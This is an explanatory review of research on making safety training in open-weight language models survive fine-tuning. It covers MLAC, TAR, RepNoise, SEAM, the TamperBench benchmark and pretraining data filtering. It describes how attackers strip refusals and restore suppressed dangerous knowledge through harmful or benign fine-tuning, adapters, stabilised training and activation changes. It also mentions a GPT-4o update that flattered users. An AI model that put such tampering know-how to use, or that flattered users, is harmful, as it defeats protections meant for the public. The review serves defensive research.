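# Making safeguards survive fine-tuning: tamper-resistant training and pretraining data filtering

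## Why does fine-tuning undo safety training, and what was the first proposed remedy?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests over the internet. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have published weights that anyone can download, run and modify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

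Developers make these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of word fragments and picks up most of its knowledge, including knowledge the developer would rather it lacked. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. In refusal training, one use of fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of declined requests, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, until the model turns harmful requests away. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) describes refusal training as the current industry standard.

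The developer of a closed model can also screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and cut off offenders. These protections no longer apply once users download a model and run it themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can trivially disable a filter that ships with it, and that nobody can centrally monitor the copies. The developer also can't recall a release. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month.

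A lasting safeguard must therefore be built into the model's weights. Refusal training changes the weights, but fine-tuning easily undoes it. Adversarial fine-tuning means fine-tuning on harmful or restricted material to undo a safeguard, and in studies cited in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), as few as ten examples broke the refusals of aligned models. The practice is also common outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

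### A thin layer over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, offered an explanation for how ten examples can undo training that took thousands. They worked mostly with small models on artificial tasks, because there they could see what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. By their definition, a model has a capability *C* if, for the relevant inputs, a simple linear readout at some layer yields the right answer, regardless of what the model finally outputs. A model can therefore have a capability that its behaviour does not show. They found that fine-tuning rarely alters *C*. Typically it adds a small transformation *g*, which they call a "wrapper", so that the model now computes *g* applied to *C*.

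In their main experiment, they pretrained a small model to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could either learn to count *b* or keep counting *a* and add one. When pretraining had included very little counting of *b*, the model kept counting *a*, and "add one" was the wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability to count *a*. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could still recover the number of *a*'s from the intermediate layers.

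Jain and colleagues then tried something closer to real language. They trained models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Next they fine-tuned the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Two of the fine-tuned models and the control all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of this reverse fine-tuning, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 81%, against 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

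Fine-tuning can therefore restore a suppressed ability faster than it can teach one the model never learned, though with enough fine-tuning the model can still learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which covers the other family of remedies, filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data, opens with a quotation from Jain and colleagues. Jain and colleagues' evidence is limited because the models were small and the wrapper pattern was clearest when fine-tuning proceeded in small steps. Larger steps sometimes did change the underlying computation.

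If refusal is a thin wrapper, an attacker needs little fine-tuning to disturb it, because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. Harmless fine-tuning should then also damage it by accident, as Jain and colleagues warned. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in full-size language models. After fine-tuning on just 100 innocuous examples, models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. Layer-by-layer readings of the models' internal activations showed that the signal for refusal still rose through the network, but a signal for compliance rose earlier and higher and outweighed it in the last layers. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase, without retraining, halved the rate of harmful answers.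 Both results suggest that the fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests.

A companion explanation looks at quantities of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a model as a compressor of all the datasets it has learned from, and derive how its fit to each one shifts when new training disturbs it. The shift is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

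$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{P}_{\theta}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}) \approx \text{constant},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset *i* and the second factor is the change in the distance between the model's distribution and that of the dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end: the same pull stretches the soft one more. A pretraining corpus is vastly larger than a set of safety examples, so a small disturbance costs the model much of its safety training and hardly any of its pretraining. The derivation is idealised, since it treats the datasets as if the model had learned them jointly and not one after another. But in experiments on real models Ji and colleagues did see safety-trained behaviour fall away quickly and then level off near the pretrained state, and the effect grew with model size and with the amount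 of pretraining data. If that trend holds, scale alone will not fix the problem.

### What it means for a safeguard to hold

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard in an open-weight model, and that the practical aim is to make harmful tampering sufficiently difficult. Tamper-resistance is therefore measured by how much data, compute and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model's weights or internal activations. A claim of tamper-resistance means little unless it specifies the attacker. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. An equivalent rating for a model would specify the kinds of tampering and the resources available to the attacker.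 It would also use the attacker's best result rather than the average, because someone who downloads the weights can try many times in private and needs to succeed only once.

A safeguard must resist fine-tuning and also keep the model useful. A model with random weights would hold no dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover, but it would be useless. Every test of a safeguard therefore needs to measure performance in both the forget domain (the knowledge the safeguard should remove) and the retain domain (the knowledge it should leave intact). Casper and colleagues note that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning have tended to cause major losses in general knowledge and fluency.

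For the forget domain, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and built at a cost of more than $200,000. Its multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions, while the public set described in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) has 3,668. Because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard, the experts who wrote the questions chose knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the dangerous kind. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

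In the same paper, Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method (training a finished model to lose or suppress particular knowledge) to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its score on the benchmark's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the score expected from guessing. Its average on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects used to measure what the model retained, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores dropped steeply on introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the removed material.

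A model that scores well above the 25% expected from guessing may be good at taking tests but know very little biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

### Self-destructing models

The first proposal for a safeguard built to survive fine-tuning came before both the benchmark and the wrapper account. A Stanford group first circulated the idea in 2022 and set it out in *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which begins by reviewing existing ways of releasing a model safely. Licences need someone to enforce them across borders. Vetting recipients of the weights had just failed for Meta, whose first Llama model leaked onto file-sharing networks. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a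 filter that blanked out offensive pictures, but users removed it by deleting a few lines of code. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should assume the weights will get out and make the weights themselves as harmless as possible.

They called their goal task blocking. The developer picks a harmful task and trains the model so that adapting it to that task is no easier than starting from scratch, while it stays useful for the tasks the developer wants. They measured success by what the attacker gains from having the released model at all:

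$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta^{r}$ is a randomly initialised model, $D_n$ is a set of *n* examples of the harmful task, and $\mathcal{M}$ is performance on that task. Each *f* is one way of adapting a model, drawn from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of ways the attacker has the resources to try. The formula is the best result the attacker can reach from the released model minus the best result reachable from the random one with the same data. Ideally, this difference is zero or less. If 50 examples get the released model to 80% and the random one to 65%, the attacker gains 15 points from pretraining.

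This formula measures only the data an attacker needs. An attacker with plenty of examples could train even a randomly initialized model to do the task, so the pretrained model's value to them is the computing time it saves. Henderson and colleagues defined a second measure for that case, the compute needed to reach a given performance from random weights minus the compute needed from the released weights, but did not test it.

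Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) is a training method that simulates a fine-tuning attack. It starts with a pretrained model, a dataset for the desired task and a dataset for the harmful task, and runs two nested loops.

The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the current weights on the harmful task for *K* steps and recording the remaining error after each step. As training goes on, the method also adjusts the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack more effective.

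The outer loop plays the developer. It goes back to the weights as they stood before the simulated attack and changes them so that the same attack would have ended worse:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta}\Big(\ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{h}_{k}\Big)$$

The update lowers $\ell^{d}$, the error on the wanted task. The minus sign makes it raise the sum, which is the average error on the harmful task over the *K* simulated steps, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Without $\ell^{d}$, the quickest way to defeat the attacker would be to ruin the whole network. Henderson and colleagues describe the result as a set of weights from which training on the wanted task proceeds smoothly, while training on the harmful task gets stuck in a poor local minimum. An attacker could escape by resetting part of the network, but would lose some of the expensive pretraining.

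When the harmful task is a yes-or-no question, a model can maximise its error by being wrong every time, and an attacker can then get the right answers by flipping its answers. A refinement to MLAC therefore recalibrates the simulated attacker's outputs before scoring them, so that consistently wrong answers are no longer rewarded. This helped modestly in the tests.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Identifying the profession was the desired task, and identifying the gender was the harmful one, standing in for a state that sorts people by identity. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because the original pronouns made gender too easy to identify. With those pronouns, a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy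 from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for the method to remove.

They then attacked their own model. Each simulated adversary got 50 trials to find the best fine-tuning settings, and they repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and data. They also favoured the adversary by letting it choose its settings using the full evaluation set. The blocked model still identified gender only about as well as a randomly initialised one, regardless of the amount of data. An older technique, adversarial censoring, had no visible effect. It removes information about the harmful task from the model's current representations without simulating any fine-tuning, and is equivalent to MLAC with *K* set to zero and no recalibration. MLAC's protection evidently came from simulating fine-tuning, and 16 simulated steps were enough against adversaries who fine-tuned for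 up to 1,000.

The blocked model learned the wanted task, identifying professions, from few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did. Henderson and colleagues point out that this comparison favors their method, because MLAC had trained on that task. They left to later work the question of whether a blocked model could still learn other useful tasks, which is the main reason to download one.

They acknowledged the remaining gaps. They had tested one tiny model on one pair of tasks. The developer has to know the harm in advance and collect data for it, which can itself be risky. The adversaries used ordinary fine-tuning, the kind of attack the inner loop had rehearsed, and drew their examples from the same collection of biographies. The jump from 16 steps to 1,000 is therefore evidence that the block holds against longer attacks of a familiar kind, but it is little evidence that the block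 would hold against unfamiliar ones. Gender in a short biography is also far simpler to hide than expert knowledge spread through billions of weights. Other researchers took on that harder target when they applied the rehearsal idea to large language models in a method called Tamper Attack Resistance, or TAR.

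## Can a large language model be trained to resist fine-tuning?

TAR builds on MLAC's idea of simulating an attack during training, then adjusting the weights so that the attack would have been less successful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They assumed an attacker who can change the weights freely and run 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded attackers with a large fraction of the original pretraining budget, who could train an unprotected model of their own.

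### How TAR works

TAR starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't yet have to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call random mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each word fragment in text from the domain to be forgotten, then trains the model until its internal activations on that text align with those vectors. The model also trains on ordinary text to keep its other abilities.

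Then comes tamper-resistance training, a loop that runs 750 times:

1. Starting from the current weights, simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on forget-domain text for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along the attack, test the model on forget-domain text that the simulated attacker did not train on. Compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack is failing.
3. Compute a retain loss on the weights as they stood before the attack. It is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activations on that text stay close to those of the model from the first stage.
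4. Discard the attacked weights, return to the earlier ones and adjust them to lower both losses.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

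Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the set of weights an attacker obtains, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the collection of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the held-back dangerous text, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary text. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each goal counts. In words, the released model should score badly, on average, on dangerous text after an attack and well on ordinary text before any attack.

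Solving this exactly would require tracing how every weight affects the outcome of 64 further training steps, which takes too much computation for a model this size. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the change that would have helped at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

MLAC was designed to maximize the attacker's loss. In a language model this is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next word fragment. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this objective on Llama, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. The defence raised the start of the attacker's learning curve but left the rest almost unchanged.

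They replaced it with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next fragments:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

To succeed, an attacker has to make the model concentrate probability on the right fragments, which lowers entropy. If entropy is still near its maximum after an attack, the model assigns almost equal probability to every fragment, so the attack has failed. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

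Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one enormous error early in an attack can make up for many small errors later. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and once the early steps reach that limit, training can improve only the later ones. Tamirisa and colleagues capped the attacker's loss in their comparison and still saw the early spike, so this can't be the whole explanation, and their case for entropy rests mainly on the experiment.

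### What TAR's developers found

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the protected model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, each lasting 500 steps and repeated three times. The table gives their biosecurity results. The first two columns of figures are scores on the WMDP biology questions, and the last is the score on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attacks | Retained knowledge |
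|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Unlearning method from the WMDP paper | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Random mapping alone | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| Tamper-resistance training alone | 47.3% | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| Full TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Ordinary unlearning looked almost as good as TAR until someone fine-tuned the model. The simulated attacks account for nearly all of TAR's resistance, since the average score after attack is the same with or without random mapping. Random mapping mainly lowers the score before an attack, and including it reduced the model's score on retained knowledge by almost eight points. A lower value of $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ preserved more knowledge but gave less resistance, with scores of 62.5% on retained knowledge and 39.9% after attack.

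The method did much less to protect refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%), and its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Henderson and colleagues had left open whether a blocked model could still learn other useful things. The results for TAR are partly encouraging. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But an attack that TAR defeats also leaves the model poor at everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem, though they acknowledge that the same damage would occur if an innocent user's data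 happened to include forget-domain text.

Early signs suggested that the protection depended on which attacks the training had simulated. One attack, which combined harmless and dangerous text, broke an intermediate version and raised its biosecurity score to 58.7%. Adding a short version of the same attack to the training cut the post-attack score to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one, but with open weights a patch helps only if it is made before release.

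### What happened when others repeated the attacks

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a re-evaluation published in December 2024, Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released model, using the original code. They ran each 1,000-step attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the reruns, the highest score from each attack was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

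The original figures were real results, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but each came from a single run and results varied widely between runs. An attacker could rerun the attack and get a better result. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and traced it to a fault in a widely used software library. The fault had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks presented data in orders already used in training. After correcting this, they found that protection held consistently for 500 steps and became erratic beyond that. In the published version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, not thousands. That is still several times the 64 steps of the simulated attacks, but they had set out to stop an attacker who could run at least 1,000.

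Averaging had also hidden a known weakness. Of the 28 attacks in the first version, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset. Only two used a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Those two largely broke the safeguard, as the TAR paper reported, but they barely moved the average. Qi and colleagues judge a safeguard by its worst case, which here means those two attacks rather than the average.

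They also found that in the attacks that failed, the first few steps produced extremely large changes to the weights, which seem to have wrecked the model before it could learn anything. When an attacker kept early training stable, the biosecurity score recovered reliably. Much of TAR's protection therefore seems to have come from instability at the start of fine-tuning. That makes it fragile, because practitioners routinely stabilise training for ordinary reasons.

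Qi and colleagues also tested whether TAR had removed the knowledge at all. They fine-tuned the TAR model only on text from the retain domain, which should have taught it nothing about the forbidden subject, and it recovered most of its biosecurity score. They found the same weakness in RepNoise, a defence published by Rosati and colleagues in 2024 that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer. The original evaluation had also used a fixed data order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the worst run at two of the attack strengths was about as harmful as the same attack on an undefended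 model. Both defences look like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues described, though they are harder to remove.

### What TAR did to the rest of the model

The fall in the model's MMLU score from 67.3% to 54.7% understated the damage. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the right letter even if it has trouble writing a coherent answer. This model often wrote nonsense. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, Qi and colleagues measured a fall from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on a programming test the score fell from 54.7% to 21.1%.

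TAR made the model's answers to biology questions particularly poor. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the TAR model frequently gave garbled replies. Perplexity, which is higher when text is less fluent, rose from 3.8 for the original model to 16.4. An earlier release of the TAR model had scored only 5.0 but was less safe. It scored near 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat and read its full replies. The developers found biology text in the data they had used to preserve general abilities, removed it and retrained the model. This closed the gap between the two formats but made the model much worse at ordinary biology. TAR had also weakened the model's existing refusals, raising compliance with one set of harmful requests from 4.3% to 18.8%.

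Qi and colleagues accept that TAR makes some attacks harder, that such methods may increase the resources an attacker needs, and that later versions may do better. They also think a defence that only stopped users from removing safeguards by accident would be useful, as long as its developers stated that limit. But they object to broad claims of durability. They want developers to specify which attacker each safeguard is meant to resist and to test it with repeated attacks designed against it.

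### Making a successful attack ruin the model

When an attack on TAR fails, it tends to leave the model broken. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) deliberately aim for this outcome in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Their method, SEAM, takes its name and starting point from the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues. They argue that earlier defences only increase the amount of fine-tuning needed to make a model harmful, so a more intensive attack still succeeds. SEAM tries to set the weights so that fine-tuning the model to be harmful also makes it useless.

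It does this through gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that loss fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM minimises the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}}(\theta) = \cos\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big)$$

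The minimum is −1, reached when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ changes the error on ordinary tasks by roughly $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. When the gradients oppose each other, this change is positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The method has two more terms. One raises the model's error on harmful examples in advance, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its behaviour stable. Without this term, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

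Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. SEAM lowered the model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks through fine-tuning. At least on these tests, SEAM avoided the large loss of performance seen with TAR. The model stayed mostly harmless under weak attacks, but under the strongest ones its general score fell below 30% and its answers became uninformative.

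The SEAM paper counts an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score rises above 10% while its general score stays above 30%. No attack in the main comparison met both conditions. In another experiment, the researchers trained SEAM on half of the harm categories in their dataset and attacked it with the other half. Stronger attacks again destroyed the model, but the mildest one narrowly succeeded, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since an undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 27.1% under the same attack.

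An attacker who knows how SEAM works is a harder test. SEAM sets the gradients against each other at the released weights, but nothing guarantees that they stay opposed as the weights change. Such an attacker would look for a way to teach the model the harmful task while preserving its general ability. Wang and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind and report that the model resisted both, but they leave a fuller search to later work and haven't shown that the method works on very large models. After what happened to TAR and RepNoise, results from a defence's own developers deserve some caution until other people have attacked it.

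### A common test for defences

Much of the disagreement over TAR came from differences in how people ran the attacks. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a shared test, *TamperBench*, to remove these differences. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that remove every refusal but leave the model unable to reason, which would be of little use to an attacker. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

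Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with worst-case scores of roughly 0.7 or higher. The most damaging attacks generally used datasets made up almost entirely of harmless examples. Fine-tuning with no harmful intent also tended to make models more harmful. Further training by the developer had no consistent effect. It was associated with slightly lower harmfulness after tampering in Alibaba's Qwen3 models and slightly higher harmfulness in Llama 3.

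Hossain and colleagues first compared five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their ranking depends on what one asks of a defence:

- Triplet, which trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, cut average harmfulness under malicious attacks by 0.25 and largely preserved the model's abilities. Its worst-case score was only 0.01 better than that of the undefended model.
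- TAR lowered the worst case by 0.21, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.16, compared with 0.44 for the original model.

Triplet lost its lead in the revised version of the study, which calls the method CRL. One of the two automated graders gave it an average of 0.70 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for no defence and 0.41 for TAR. Lower scores suggest more safety, but the score rewards specific and convincing answers, so a model that has lost much of its general ability will tend to score lower whether or not it refuses. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from reduced ability. Two other defences in the revised version, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced usefulness even more, cutting MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to about 0.08 before any attack.

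The benchmark measures whether a model refuses to answer, not whether it lacks the knowledge to do so. It includes no model above 8 billion weights and tests general ability with only 140 questions. These limits are not evidence that the defences it covers work, because larger samples and more attacks would be more likely to expose new weaknesses than to rule out the ones already found.

Attackers can also tamper with a model without fine-tuning it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning, including a self-destructive one, remained brittle against methods that need no training. These methods can only draw on abilities the model already has, which is the main argument for keeping dangerous knowledge out of it from the start.

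## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work better?

If a model has never read the dangerous text, an attacker has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. Several companies had already mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had published how much they removed or what difference it made. The researchers trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus, changing nothing else, so they could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

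### How the filter works

The main corpus held about 410 million documents, too many to check each with a large model, so the full pipeline has two stages.

The first stage is a keyword blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues started from biology papers the WMDP team had collected as examples of sensitive knowledge. They used a language model to pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and kept 6,178 that were concentrated in those papers. Any document with two or more of these terms goes on to the second stage. The rest, more than 90% of documents, go straight into the training data.

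The second stage is a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a document is to contain the sensitive material. It is used to keep harmless documents that the blocklist flagged. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the sensitive documents, but more than half of everything it flagged was harmless. Building the classifier and running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

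The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document the blocklist flags, 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of the training but uses the classifier in the final phase, when the data are richer in science. All the models have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total.

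### What the filtered models knew

Test-taking tricks inflate scores on the usual WMDP biology exam, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that gives the model only the question. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers and count the most probable one as its choice. Because the model can't compare the options, tricks such as looking for the longest one no longer help.

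The correction made a large difference because the model with the strong filter scored 49% on the 405 discarded questions but only about 35% on the others. The table shows results before any tampering. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests, and the last column averages four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | Biology, shortcut questions removed | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
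|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

When the answer options were hidden, the strongly filtered model scored at chance level. General ability barely changed, although the strongly filtered model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, a broad academic test. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice exams. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of an unfiltered and a filtered model by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

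The unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on the original exam, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments, so their results don't show how well the same filter would work on a model that learns more from each document.

### What fine-tuning brought back

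For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful material. It trains small add-ons at several layers to keep the model's activations unchanged on ordinary text, but to turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text so that later layers can no longer use the information. A second version also disturbs the activations during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, then trains the model to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it requires a lot of computing and has a record of damaging the model.

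Circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well before tampering. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the WMDP team's sensitive papers, over 10,000 steps. The circuit-breaking models soon scored as high as the unfiltered model again. The filtered models also improved, but they scored below the unfiltered model throughout the attack. O'Brien (2026), the lead author, described the final scores in a forum post as "well below the no-filtering baseline". A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), says the lost performance was recovered within 10,000 steps in the same experiment, which doesn't match this account.

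"Resistance to 10,000 steps" therefore means that the filtered models had not caught up by then, though they may have learned something. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over post-training methods, which fine-tuning had consistently undone within several hundred steps. But steps are a rough unit, because the number of examples per step can vary. By the figures O'Brien and colleagues collected, their attack processed about 160,000 examples, compared with at most 64,000 in the tests of TAR by Tamirisa and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, which makes it at least two and a half times as long.

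The two defences differed more clearly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless text. After training on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is what we would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. Training on unrelated text can disrupt a defence that hides knowledge, as it did with TAR and RepNoise, but it can't supply missing facts about viruses.

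Filtering did less well against an attack that altered the model's internal activations directly. This attack worked on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the model better at guessing between options, though they did not confirm this.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) has since raised a more serious doubt. It retested a released *Deep Ignorance* model and found that the model's advantage could vanish or even reverse after a change that took little compute and left its behaviour the same. The researchers used much shorter attacks than the original tests did, and they don't conclude that filtering is useless. But how quickly a model relearns a subject evidently depends on more than whether its training data covered that subject.

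### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can also use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 sensitive biology papers and had a language model write a question about each that non-experts should find hard without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

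Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model processes biological text, whatever its source. Filtered models with circuit breaking added tended to answer wrongly even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination also made filtered models more resistant to prompts padded with worked examples and to changes in their internal activations. But no defence or combination withstood fine-tuning the model and then giving it documents, because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the documents provide the information that was filtered out.

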